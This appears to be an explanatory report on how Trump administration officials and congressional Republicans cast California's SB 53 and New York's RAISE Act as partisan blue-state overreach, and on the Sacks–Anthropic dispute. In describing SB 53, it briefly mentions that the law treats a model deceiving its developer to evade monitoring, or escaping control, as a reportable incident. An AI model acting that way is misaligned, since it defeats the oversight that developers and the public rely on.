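# How federal Republicans framed state frontier AI laws as blue-state overreach, and whether it made AI safety law partisan

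## The state laws, the federal officials and what partisan coding means

Frontier AI laws are state laws that aim to prevent catastrophes such as mass-casualty weapons or large cyberattacks by putting duties on the developers of the most powerful AI models, known as frontier models. California enacted the first in September 2025, and New York followed in December. Democrats govern both states and were the chief sponsors of both laws. That same year, advisers to President Donald Trump and Republican members of Congress attacked the laws as the work of AI "doomers" (a dismissive label for people who think advanced AI could cause a catastrophe), of the AI company Anthropic, which had backed California's bill, or of "woke" Democratic states. Whether those charges were fair, and whether they made preventing AI catastrophes a partisan issue, depends on what the laws require.

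### California's SB 53

SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, is mostly a disclosure law. Its author is Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator. According to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025), the state Senate passed an early version 37–0 on 28 May 2025, the Assembly passed an amended one 59–7 on 12 September, and the Senate accepted the changes 29–8 the next day. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on 29 September, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

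The law covers two tiers of developer, according to the full text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). A "frontier developer" has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations, including those used for later fine-tuning. A "large frontier developer" also had, together with its affiliates, more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. A company that only builds products on someone else's model, without training it further, is in neither tier.

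Most of the burden falls on large developers. Each must write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", a document explaining how the company tests its models for dangerous capabilities, what it does when it finds them, how it uses outside evaluators, and how it protects unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. The framework must also cover models that the company uses only internally. Every frontier developer, large or not, must publish a short transparency report with each new model, and large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments. No state official approves a model before release. The company sets its own danger thresholds, and the state can penalise it for failing to follow its framework.

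The definition of catastrophic risk is narrow. It covers only a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision; or evading the control of its developer or user. The definition does not include biased outputs or political slant.

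A frontier developer must report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If it finds an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Critical safety incidents include a loss of control of a model that kills or injures someone. They also include a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke it.

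Whistleblower protection covers employees whose job is to assess or manage these risks. A developer may not retaliate against them for taking well-founded concerns to the state attorney general, federal authorities or their superiors, and a large developer must give them an anonymous way to report concerns internally. The penalty clause names only large frontier developers. It sets a maximum of $1 million for each violation of the publishing and reporting rules, and only the attorney general can sue for it.

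### New York's RAISE Act

The Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, sponsored by Assemblymember Alex Bores and State Senator Andrew Gounardes, began as a tougher bill. Both houses passed that version on 12 June 2025, the Senate by 58–1 according to PolicyRisk's *New York S 6953* (2025). It barred developers from releasing a model that they themselves had judged to create an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", and allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

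Governor Kathy Hochul wanted something closer to California's law. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026), she reportedly threatened either to replace the whole text with California's or to veto the bill, then settled with Bores on a mixture of the two. They used New York's chapter amendment procedure, in which the governor signs a bill as passed and lawmakers later enact the changes they have agreed with her. Hochul signed on 19 December 2025, a week after Trump issued Executive Order 14365 against state AI laws, as Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025) noted. Lawmakers introduced the amendments in early January. AlgeriaTech's *What the RAISE Act Does*, relying on a law firm's client alert, says she signed them on 27 March 2026.

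"The RAISE Act" can therefore mean two different texts, and an objection to the June 2025 bill may not apply to the law that takes effect on 1 January 2027. The amendments removed the ban on releasing dangerous models and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. They also ended coverage of "distilled" models, which are smaller systems trained to imitate larger ones. The thresholds for coverage and the definition of catastrophic risk now match California's, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* finds that the two laws require identical frameworks and transparency reports.

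Several of the remaining differences make New York's law stricter. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, not 15 days. The final text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* creates an office within the state's Department of Financial Services that can write rules and consider further reporting requirements. Large developers must file a statement with that office every two years, disclose their major owners and pay a share of the office's costs. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day. New York's law is weaker on whistleblower protections because lawmakers dropped that section before the bill passed. MultiState reports that Bores's office believes the state's labour law already covers most of the same conduct.

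The laws also differ in where they apply. New York's covers only models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state. California's has no such clause, so Morrison Foerster thinks it may apply beyond the state's borders. This is relevant to the complaint that one state was governing the rest of the country.

### SB 1047 and the Colorado AI Act

Critics of state AI law often conflated SB 53 and the RAISE Act with two other measures. One was SB 1047, an earlier bill by Wiener that the California legislature passed at the end of August 2024. It would have required developers of the most expensive models to be able to shut them down completely, hire outside auditors every year, and hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024, exactly a year before he signed SB 53. According to the California Assembly Committee on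 Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), he then convened an expert working group to draft a policy framework, and SB 53 grew out of that group's recommendations. Goodwin's *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025) calls SB 1047 a stricter version of the law that followed.

The Colorado AI Act deals with a different subject, algorithmic discrimination. The state Senate passed it on 3 May 2024 and the House on 8 May, and Governor Jared Polis, a Democrat, signed it on 17 May. It required developers of "high-risk" systems, which help decide matters such as hiring, lending or housing, to take reasonable care against such discrimination, according to the summary in the Colorado General Assembly's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Whether a developer was covered did not depend on computing power.

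Colorado never enforced the act. Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape* reports that the start date slipped from February to 30 June 2026 and that, after a federal lawsuit, the state's attorney general said he would not enforce the original law that summer. On 14 May 2026 Polis signed a replacement, which Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) describes as disclosure duties and consumer rights for automated decisions. Bloomberg Law's *Overhaul of Colorado AI Bias Law Headed to Polis for Signature* (2026) reported that the rewrite left out the original law's bias audits and a diversity provision that the Justice Department had challenged.

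| Measure | Harm it addresses | Status |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (California) | Mass-casualty weapons, attacks on critical infrastructure and comparable harms | Vetoed 29 September 2024 |
| SB 53 (California) | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from weapons, unsupervised attacks or crimes, or loss of control | In effect since 1 January 2026 |
| RAISE Act (New York) | The same harms as SB 53 | In effect from 1 January 2027 |
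| Colorado AI Act | Discrimination in decisions about jobs, loans, housing and the like | Replaced 14 May 2026 |

Disliking Colorado's discrimination rules is not in itself a reason to dislike SB 53. An objection to bans on releasing models applies to SB 1047 and to the RAISE Act as it stood in June 2025, but not to either of the frontier laws that have been enacted.

### What preemption means

Much of the federal argument concerned preemption, in which federal law overrides state law. The US Constitution makes valid federal law supreme over state law, so Congress can pass a statute that expressly overrides state rules on a subject. Courts can also find that a statute does so by implication, for instance when a company cannot obey both sets of rules at once. A preemptive federal law may replace state rules with a national standard or remove them without replacing them. The moratorium that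 Congress considered in 2025, a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, was close to the second kind. Floor preemption is milder because it overrides weaker state laws but leaves stricter ones in force.

By its own terms, SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it, and it lets California accept compliance with an equivalent or stricter federal incident-reporting rule in place of its own. New York's amended law has a similar provision for incident reports. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* quotes Newsom's signing statement, which defended state action "especially in the absence of a comprehensive federal framework." SB 53 also overrides any city or county rules on catastrophic risk from frontier developers adopted since the start of 2025.

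### The federal officials

David Sacks, a venture capitalist, was the most prominent of the critics. Trump chose him in December 2024 as the White House's AI and crypto "czar", an informal title for a coordinating adviser. Sacks held the role as a special government employee, which allowed him to work 130 days a year, and he did not work them consecutively. Some accounts say he left in May 2026, but Reuters reported that he told Bloomberg Television on 26 March that his time as a special government employee had ended. An administration official confirmed his departure the same day to the Daily Signal, a conservative news site (Mitchell, 2026, *David Sacks Out as AI and Crypto Czar*). He went on to co-chair the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, which can make recommendations on AI and other technology. He therefore spoke as the White House's lead voice on AI in 2025,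 and as an outside adviser with a formal role after March 2026.

His co-chair is Michael Kratsios, Trump's science and technology adviser. Kratsios was the government's chief technology officer in Trump's first term and has directed the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy since the Senate confirmed him in March 2025. Sriram Krishnan, a former partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, joined the White House as senior policy adviser on AI and worked closely with Sacks. Trump announced Krishnan's appointment in December 2024 too.

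The two most important Republicans in Congress on this issue are Ted Cruz and Jay Obernolte. Cruz, a senator from Texas since 2013, became chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee, which handles most technology legislation, in January 2025. Obernolte has represented a California district in the House since 2021 and led the House's bipartisan task force on AI in 2024. He previously served in the California Assembly, part of the legislature whose AI laws he wants Congress to override.

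### Partisan coding and how to test for it

Partisan coding is the process by which people come to see a policy as belonging to one party and judge it by party rather than content. The cause is usually suspected to be party cues, the signals that leaders send about which position their supporters should take. A voter who has never read SB 53 may still learn that it is a Democratic law and decide on that basis. A state legislator with a few hundred other bills to consider may do the same.

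If catastrophic-risk law has acquired a party label in this way, the change should be visible in three places:

1. Officeholders: Republicans divide from Democrats when they vote on such laws.
2. Statehouses: Republican-led states stop proposing or passing them.
3. Voters: Republican voters move away from them, by more than Democratic voters do.

Each test can mislead. A Republican who votes for preemption may still want a strict federal safety law, because the vote is about which level of government should regulate. Votes on the duties themselves are better evidence, though there are fewer of them. Most state bills fail whatever their subject. MultiState counted well over 1,000 AI-related bills in 2025 and a little over 100 enacted, so a few failed bills in Republican states prove little unless similar bills did better there before, or did better in Democratic states at the same time. Showing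 a change in voters' views requires repeated polls with similarly worded questions, and a question about "regulating AI" is not similar enough to one about "requiring safety plans from the largest developers".

Congress could split on party lines over a law that Republican voters continue to support, because officeholders follow these disputes closely and most voters do not.

Even a clear gap between the parties would not show that Sacks and his allies caused it. Republicans were warier of business regulation than Democrats long before anyone drafted a frontier AI law, and some would have opposed SB 53 even if the White House had stayed silent. Federal critics may also have targeted these laws because Democrats had already passed them. A Republican governor might shelve a bill because a company lobbied against it, or because the state might lose federal money, without coming to see AI safety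 as a Democratic cause. Democratic governors have also resisted such bills. Newsom vetoed SB 1047, and Hochul insisted on weakening the RAISE Act.

No senator voted against SB 53 in May 2025, but eight did in September. The Assembly had amended the bill four times in between, so the senators were not voting on the same text. The change in votes alone therefore doesn't show that federal Republicans' fight over the moratorium that summer turned senators against the bill.

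Better evidence would start with a partisan gap that opened or widened after the attacks began. It would be stronger if the gap were wider on frontier AI laws than on AI rules the critics left alone, such as protections for children. Experiments come closest to isolating the cause, because researchers can show a party cue to randomly chosen respondents and withhold it from the rest. But a cue that moves opinion in a survey may never have reached most voters outside it. Finding no gap would not quite rule out an effect either, since support among Republicans might have grown faster without the messaging.

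## Public statements that Democratic states were imposing their politics on the nation

Republicans in Congress were attacking Democratic states' AI laws by June 2025, three months before California had a frontier AI law. Cruz was then trying to keep the moratorium in the Senate's budget bill, despite resistance from several Republican colleagues. Over the next six months, Cruz, Trump and Sacks made two distinct complaints. The structural complaint was that a state as large as California ends up writing the rules for AI companies everywhere, and that differing state rules cost small firms the most. The ideological complaint was that Democratic states were forcing progressive content into the models. A person could accept either complaint without accepting the other, and the speakers mostly had different laws in mind when they made each one.

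### What Republicans said between June and December 2025

Steve Daines, a Republican senator from Montana, made a mild version of the structural complaint in late June. He told Privacy Daily (*Cruz Says AI Moratorium Won’t Impact Tennessee Copyright Law*) that both sides of the moratorium debate had a good argument. He said he believed strongly in federalism, but "I also fear what some of the states, like California and New York" were doing. He feared "headwinds" for American innovation. He didn't mention a specific bill, though New York's legislature had passed the RAISE Act about two weeks before. Chuck Grassley of Iowa leaned towards the moratorium for a nonpartisan reason. He compared AI with agriculture, where he saw the same trouble with "every state passing something different".

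On 28 June Cruz told the Daily Caller News Foundation, a conservative news service, that California had passed a bill "so left-wing that even [Newsom] wasn't willing to sign it". He said Colorado's law "turns AI into the left's DEI [diversity, equity and inclusion] police", and that any Republican who voted to strip out the moratorium should buy a T-shirt declaring support for "the DEI speech police". He predicted that without the moratorium, people who asked an AI system the way to the supermarket would get directions for changing their child's sex.

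He was referring to California's SB 1047. Its safety duties concerned mass-casualty weapons and attacks on infrastructure, not diversity, so by "left-wing" he presumably meant heavy regulation. But mentioning the bill alongside Colorado's law and the T-shirt made it sound like part of the same project. The Senate removed the moratorium three days later.

The theme came back on 16 September at Politico's AI and technology summit in Washington, three days after the legislature passed SB 53 and while the bill was awaiting Newsom's decision. According to the law firm Akin Gump's *Politico AI/Tech Summit* (2025), Krishnan, Cruz and Brendan Carr, the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, all criticised California's AI regulations there. The Hill quotes Krishnan saying the administration doesn't "want California to set the rules for AI across the country."

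Cruz asked the summit's audience whether they wanted "Karen Bass and comrade Mamdani" setting the rules for AI, according to a news report carried by the Christian Community Forum. Bass is the mayor of Los Angeles, and Zohran Mamdani, a democratic socialist, was then the Democratic candidate for mayor of New York. Cruz used nearly the same line at an Axios event that week, adding Newsom's name, according to the automated transcript in PolitiQuote's *There is no way for AI to develop reasonably*. *We Must Do Both*, his Senate Commerce Committee's digest of both appearances, omits the line.

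The remark was wrong about SB 53, the bill then awaiting signature. It overrides new city and county rules on catastrophic risk from frontier developers, so Bass could not have added her own. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reported that the particular law Cruz named at the Politico summit was Colorado's, which he said required audits to ensure that outcomes met diversity goals.

Two days later House Republicans held a hearing titled "AI at a Crossroads: A Nationwide Strategy or Californication?" Kevin Kiley, a Republican congressman from California, said at a hearing that week that the risk of his state driving AI policy for the entire country was "a very real one". Governor Newsom's office responded in *Californication of AI* (2025), calling the hearing ridiculous, telling Cruz to "be quiet" and describing Republicans as running in fear. Democrats were now putting party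 labels on the subject too, and a Republican voter who came to think of SB 53 as Newsom's law could have learned that from Newsom. This makes it harder to blame only one side for the subject becoming associated with a party.

That autumn, Cruz said California's new tech laws were motivating him to try again to overrule the states, Punchbowl News reported in *Cruz says California AI laws should spur preemption*.

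Sacks made both complaints at length on the All-In podcast, which he co-hosts. *Biggest LBO Ever, SPAC 2.0, Open Source AI Models* (2025), a page on All-In Predictions, a site that tracks forecasts made on the show, dates the episode to 3 October, four days after Newsom signed SB 53. In MeriTalk's paraphrase, Sacks said that SB 53 wasn't bad by itself. He expected trouble when start-ups had to work out each state's separate reports and deadlines. He thought this might be worse than the European Union, which had at least tried to create a single authority: "We're gonna have 50. They're gonna have one." His complaint about "woke AI" was directed at Colorado.

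He also said Republicans had abandoned the moratorium because they did not want to be seen helping Big Tech, which he accused of censoring them during the pandemic. But he expected that "more Republicans will come on board" once they realised that the blue states' laws were bad for conservatives. None of the other critics came so close to describing the blue-state argument as a way of winning over their own party. The argument gave Republicans a reason to support preemption even if they had no sympathy for technology companies.

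Trump joined in on 18 November, the day after House Majority Leader Steve Scalise had said, according to Fox News, that party leaders might put preemption into the annual defence bill to prevent "regulatory chaos". Trump's short Truth Social post, quoted in Axios' *Trump backs ban on state AI laws* (2025), contains both complaints. He said that AI investment was making the US economy the "HOTTEST" in the world and that overregulation by the states threatened this growth. He then claimed that "Some States are even trying to embed DEI ideology into AI models", producing "Woke AI", and reminded readers of "Black George Washington". He demanded one federal standard in place of "a patchwork of 50 State Regulatory Regimes" and promised that it could protect children and prevent censorship. The version quoted a month later in the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Ensures a National Policy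 Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) adds that China would otherwise "easily catch us".

He named no state or law, and his one example involved neither. It was a picture of a Black founding father, which Quartz noted came from an AI tool made by Google. The picture appeared in February 2024, three months before Colorado's governor signed the law that Republicans most often called woke.

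Trump combined the two complaints at the US-Saudi Investment Forum the same week. According to Forbes, he said state rules would be a disaster "because you'll have one woke state and you'll have to do all woke."

The day after Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December, Sacks talked about compliance costs for start-ups on Bloomberg Television, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Czar Unsure on Targeting California* (2025). Also after the signing, he accused blue states on the Fox Business programme *Kudlow* of trying to put "their woke ideology" into AI models and said the administration wanted to stop it. He describes only one law, Colorado's, in Fox Business' *White House AI czar blasts blue states for inserting 'woke ideology'*.

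Sacks made his longest remarks on SB 53 on 16 December, in The Hugh Hewitt Show's *David Sacks, President Trump’s Czar On AI* (2025). Hewitt, a conservative radio host, asked whether California was trying to "screw up" AI. Sacks said yes, and called SB 53's reporting rules "burdensome in and of itself, and now multiplied by 50". This was harsher than MeriTalk's account of his views ten weeks earlier, though MeriTalk's paraphrasing may explain part of the difference. He claimed that Wiener had 17 more bills ready, and that Trump was the only elected official who could protect the red states from California. Yet he objected to SB 53 because of expense and delay, not ideology, and he sounded unsure that the administration would sue over it. He said California would "at some point" do something unacceptable, and that the government would be selective about which laws it challenged. Newsom had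 already responded to the order in the Office of the Governor of California's *Trump’s AI executive order advances corruption, not innovation*, accusing Trump and Sacks of "running a con".

None of these speakers named the RAISE Act. Daines and Cruz mentioned New York only as a place where Democrats were, or soon might be, making rules. Timing partly explains this, since Hochul did not sign the act until 19 December. But New York's legislature had passed a much tougher version in June, and Colorado's law came up repeatedly even though it wasn't in effect either.

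### Whether California sets the rules for everyone

An AI company usually trains one model and sells it across the country. If California requires a safety plan for that model, the plan also covers the model Texans use, even though they can't vote in California's elections. Andrew Lokay, an analyst at Beacon Policy Advisors, told The Hill in September 2025 that companies might apply the state's rules everywhere to save trouble. In April 2026, Axios' *California cements its role as the national testing ground for AI rules* judged it likely that companies would treat California's rules as a de facto national standard.

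Newsom himself has supplied some of the best evidence for Sacks's point that California can reach nearly every important AI developer. His office says that California is home to 33 of the 50 leading privately held AI companies, and that the Bay Area took 51% of American AI start-up funding in the year to mid-2025. It cites these figures as proof that the industry thrives under California's laws, though they can't show that about SB 53, which had not yet taken effect. Newsom has also been open about wanting the state to lead. He told an audience in September 2025 that its dominance gave it "a sense of responsibility and accountability to lead".

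The other structural complaint was that companies would have to follow too many sets of rules. Sacks asked Hewitt's listeners to imagine companies filing reports with 50 regulators, under 50 sets of definitions and 50 deadlines. Start-ups can't spread the cost of lawyers over billions in revenue as giant companies can. The American Innovators Network, which lobbies for start-ups, made the same case for the moratorium in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Conservatives, Little Tech, and Business Leaders Voice Support*, saying that its members faced state rules "on a paper-thin budget". At the Politico summit, Cruz argued that the Constitution gives Congress power over interstate commerce precisely so that states don't impose conflicting rules on a national market.

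Some Democrats also want Congress to preempt state AI laws. At the "Californication" hearing, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, pointed out that Colorado's governor, Jared Polis, had asked Congress to preempt laws like the one he had signed. As a Democrat, Polis had no obvious reason to help Republicans campaign against Democratic states.

Supporters of preemption usually cite the number of state AI bills. OpenAI (2025) warned Newsom in an August letter about the risk of a patchwork drawn from "some subset of the 1,000" then moving through state legislatures, and Sacks also cited 1,000 on *Kudlow*. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies, counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025 and 131 enacted, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).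 The Next Web (2026) puts the number introduced at 1,208, up from 635 in 2024 and fewer than 200 in 2023. Either count for 2025 is a large increase over 2024, and a company that has to follow all of these bills needs staff to do so.

CCIA's tally of bills is a poor measure of legal burden, though. About 12% of the bills became law, and the tally covers anything related to AI. The laws that Newsom's office lists for California include rules on sexual deepfakes, performers' digital likenesses and scam robocalls. A ban on faked election adverts also raises the count, but it adds no safety paperwork for frontier developers. CCIA's chief economist, Trevor Wagener, has also estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue he expects from faster AI adoption, and the figure rests on CCIA's own assumptions.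 The estimate covers state AI laws as a whole, so it is little guide to the cost of SB 53.

Bill counts don't support the idea that state AI legislation is mainly a blue-state problem. Thierer, in *Blue States Plot to Defeat Trump's AI Policy Vision*, says that California, Colorado, Illinois and New York accounted for almost a quarter of more than 1,000 bills, but those states also hold a little under a quarter of the US population. Republicans govern the four states that signed the most AI bills in 2025 after California, which were Texas, Montana, Utah and Arkansas, according to CalMatters' *Trump’s new order against AI regulation hits California especially hard*.

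Sacks partly conceded on All-In that the problem was not confined to Democratic states. Red-state proposals generally had "a lighter touch", he said, but legislators everywhere seemed driven by "the imperative to do something on AI", without being sure what. If he is right, a federal standard would restrain Republican legislatures as much as Democratic ones. The objection to states regulating AI separately would still stand, but most of the reason for blaming Democratic states in particular would be gone.

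The structural complaint is also in some tension with itself. In a single answer to Hewitt, Sacks claimed both that every company follows California's rules nationwide and that all 50 states go their own way. The first would give the country one rulebook, while the second would mean California isn't in charge. The claims fit together only if a company must obey whichever state is strictest on each point, so that every new law adds requirements.

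SB 53 and the RAISE Act are a fair test of that stronger version. Morrison Foerster found that the two laws require identical safety frameworks and transparency reports, so a company that complies with SB 53 already does most of what New York requires. New York also requires faster incident reports, and filings and fees for its new office, but these are small additions for a company with more than $500 million in revenue. The laws are this similar because Hochul insisted on moving New York's bill towards California's, which is roughly the opposite of what one would expect from the patchwork argument.

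The state laws may not stay similar. New York's office can write its own rules, and The New Republic's *Risk Assessment* describes similar bills moving through the legislatures of Michigan, Massachusetts and Illinois. Sacks's "multiplied by 50" was a forecast about states that had not yet acted. The extra burden will grow slowly if those states copy California, but his forecast will prove correct if each one changes the definitions.

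The claim about small firms is much weaker. A start-up that only builds products on another company's model falls outside SB 53, and one that trained its own frontier model, which very few could afford, would still be exempt from the safety framework requirement and the fines. So almost none of the founders whom Sacks described to Hewitt as getting "tangled up" are subject to the law.

The R Street Institute's *No Single State Should Dictate National AI Policy* cites a warning from the Chamber of Progress, a tech industry group, that a "light touch" California bill would reach beyond frontier models to all "large developers", a term the attorney general would have to define later. If that bill was SB 53, the enacted text answers the objection by setting numerical thresholds. The complaint about small firms has more force against Colorado's law, which had no computing threshold and was also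 the law Polis was worried about.

### Whether the laws put politics into the models

Sacks explained how he thought Colorado's law would lead to "woke AI." The law made both the developer of an AI system and the business using it responsible for algorithmic discrimination. Sacks read this as including disparate impact, where a rule that looks neutral has worse results for a protected group. Since a developer cannot foresee every use of its model, he argued that its only safe course would be to add a "DEI layer" that stops the model from giving any answer that might have such an impact. By this reasoning, fear of liability would be enough to produce that result, even if the law never mentioned politics.

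The argument is plausible for a hiring tool but weak for a chatbot. Colorado's act covered only systems that help make decisions such as hiring, and it required reasonable care rather than equal results. A developer could have tested its hiring software for bias without changing how a general assistant talks about history. The critics' complaint had some basis, since the original law contained bias audits and a diversity provision. Because Colorado never enforced the law, it is unknown whether developers would have built the layer that Sacks predicted.

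The mechanism does not apply to the two frontier laws, because their shared definition of catastrophic risk excludes bias and political slant. A developer cannot break either law by releasing a model that is too conservative, too progressive or unfair to a protected group.

Both laws come closest to regulating model content in their provisions on weapons. A developer that has to publish a plan for preventing expert-level help with a biological weapon will probably train its model to refuse some questions about pathogens. This restricts what the model will tell people, but the restriction applies regardless of the user's politics. Sacks told Hewitt that the administration's best legal arguments against state laws would rest on the First Amendment and interstate commerce. A First Amendment argument against SB 53 would have to challenge the requirement that companies publish safety documents,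 since the law doesn't dictate which opinions a model expresses.

Trump's "one woke state" line applies only to a state that has both an ideological law and the power to impose it on the rest of the country. Colorado had the law that Republicans called woke, but it has a much smaller market and far fewer AI companies than California. California has that power, but its frontier law doesn't address viewpoint.

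On All-In, Sacks mostly kept the two states' laws apart, complaining of paperwork in California and ideology in Colorado. But MeriTalk opened its report on the episode by saying that he blamed the states' "regulatory frenzy" for encouraging "woke AI", then said he had pointed specifically to new legislation in California and Colorado. A reader who stopped there could reasonably have concluded that California's SB 53 was a law about diversity.

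## Public statements that AI doomers and Anthropic were behind the laws

In early October 2025 Sacks attributed the rush of state AI bills to legislators who felt they had to do something about AI but weren't sure what. By the middle of the month he was blaming Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. He said it was frightening people about AI to achieve regulatory capture, meaning rules that would serve Anthropic and burden smaller rivals. His claim is right only if Anthropic caused the state bills, the laws favour it over start-ups, and its warnings about catastrophe are a pretext. The last condition is harder to check than the other two.

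### The exchange of October 2025

Sacks had distrusted Anthropic for months. On All-In in May 2025, he said that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, tended to turn legitimate concerns into sensational headlines, and that "there is an agenda here that people should be concerned about." The quotation comes from Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), an admiring account on a partisan blog. In August he wrote on X that "Doomer narratives were wrong". He reasoned that five American companies were competing hard and none had come to dominate, according to Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025).

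On 13 October Jack Clark, Anthropic's co-founder and head of policy, published *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (Clark, 2025), a talk he had given at a conference in Berkeley. He compared people today to a child who sees shapes in a dark bedroom. He said the child turns on the light and finds clothes on a chair, but people who look closely at AI find "a real and mysterious creature". He was "deeply afraid", he said, partly because AI systems were starting to help build their successors.

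His proposals were mild by comparison. He wanted companies to tell the public what worried them, listen to what worried the public, and publish data on matters such as jobs, child safety and misaligned systems (AI whose goals differ from the ones its makers intended). He did not name any state or bill. But he predicted that there would "surely be some crisis", and said that a public crisis gives policymakers "air cover for more ambitious things". Anyone who already suspected Anthropic of scaring people into regulation could have quoted that line as evidence.

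Sacks replied on X the next day that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and was "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*, Bloomberg). The post did not mention a political party.

Sharing one of Sacks's posts that week, Krishnan argued that the lobby for AI safety and effective altruism had traditionally been an ally of the left and was angry about its lost influence. Effective altruism is a movement that studies how to do the most good with money and careers, and its donors have paid for much of the research and advocacy on AI risk. Krishnan also extended the complaint about California's reach to safety groups. Nolan (2025), in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*, quotes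 him accusing them of trying to "sneak in AI laws for the entire country" through their influence in the state.

Clark told Bloomberg that he found the attack "perplexing", since Anthropic was "extremely lined up" with the administration in many areas. According to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*, Clark said Anthropic had backed SB 53 only because Congress had failed to act, and would have preferred a single federal standard. He compared the law's disclosure rules to labels on food and medicine. On X, he argued that simple rules with thresholds to protect start-ups could help the whole industry.

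On 20 October Reid Hoffman, LinkedIn's co-founder and a major Democratic donor, called Anthropic "one of the good guys" and disclosed that his venture capital firm, Greylock, had invested in it. He also praised Microsoft, Google and OpenAI, and criticised unnamed labs whose bots "sometimes go full-fascist", apparently referring to Elon Musk's xAI. Sacks answered that the leading funder of "lawfare and dirty tricks against President Trump" had vouched for Anthropic, and Musk added "Indeed." Sacks then said the real issue was Anthropic's "agenda to backdoor Woke AI and other AI regulations through Blue states like California", according to 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke*.

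Within a week, a charge that could apply to any self-interested company had become a charge about Democrats. Hoffman's defence probably made that shift easier. A Republican who knew nothing about SB 53 could now judge Anthropic by its supporters.

Amodei replied on 21 October in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (2025). The statement does not name Sacks, but Nextgov's *Anthropic CEO defends support for AI regulations, alignment with Trump policies* (2025) says Sacks's post prompted it. Amodei wrote that managing AI's effects on society "should be a matter of policy over politics" and listed the ways Anthropic worked with the administration, including a $200 million defence agreement. He said the company had disagreed with only one proposal in Trump's budget bill, the moratorium, which 99 senators had also rejected. He agreed with Republican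 senators Tom Cotton and Josh Hawley about keeping advanced chips out of China. On the "woke" charge, he cited a study by the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, which had found an earlier Claude model less politically biased than most rivals.

The study is a fair response to the claim that Claude is unusually left-leaning. It doesn't address whether SB 53 would make any model "woke", but the law's definition of catastrophic risk already rules that out.

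Sacks denied singling out Anthropic. He pointed out that the White House had recently approved Claude for government use and said the company had chosen to present itself "as a foe of the Trump administration". Amodei had once likened Trump to a "feudal warlord", which gave that claim some support. In December Amodei went to Washington to meet administration officials and senators of both parties. *Anthropic's Dario Amodei on relationship-repair tour in DC* (Jones, 2025) described the visit as an attempt to mend relations.

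Sacks had already widened the accusation in November, when he blamed public distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex", a $1 billion network that he said billionaire effective altruists had funded. Fortune (2025) reported that he named Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Sam Bankman-Fried, who founded the collapsed crypto exchange FTX and is in prison for fraud.

### Whether Anthropic caused the state bills

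Legislators had introduced every one of the frontier bills months before Anthropic supported any of them.

| Bill | Introduced | Anthropic's public position |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | February 2024 | Asked for major changes in July 2024; said in August that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs |
| SB 53 | January 2025 | Endorsed it on 8 September 2025, five days before final passage |
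| RAISE Act | March 2025 | No official position when the legislature passed it in June 2025; spoke in its favour after Hochul signed it |

Gizmodo's *Trump AI Czar Is Trying to Take Down Anthropic AI* says that Anthropic opposed SB 1047, which is a little too simple. In July 2024 the company told California legislators that it couldn't support the bill as written, objecting in particular to penalties for developers who had not yet caused any harm. Wiener accepted many of its requests, and Amodei then wrote to Newsom giving the amended bill lukewarm and uncertain approval. Anthropic had made the bill weaker, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that it was driving a regulatory frenzy, though it does fit a company that wants rules on its own terms.

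New York fits Sacks's theory less well. In June 2025, when both houses of the legislature passed the tough version of the RAISE Act, the state's strictest frontier bill, Anthropic's head of policy, Clark, was publicly criticising it. He worried that it was too broad and might put smaller companies at risk, an objection Sacks might have made himself. Bores replied that he had written the bill to exclude such companies.

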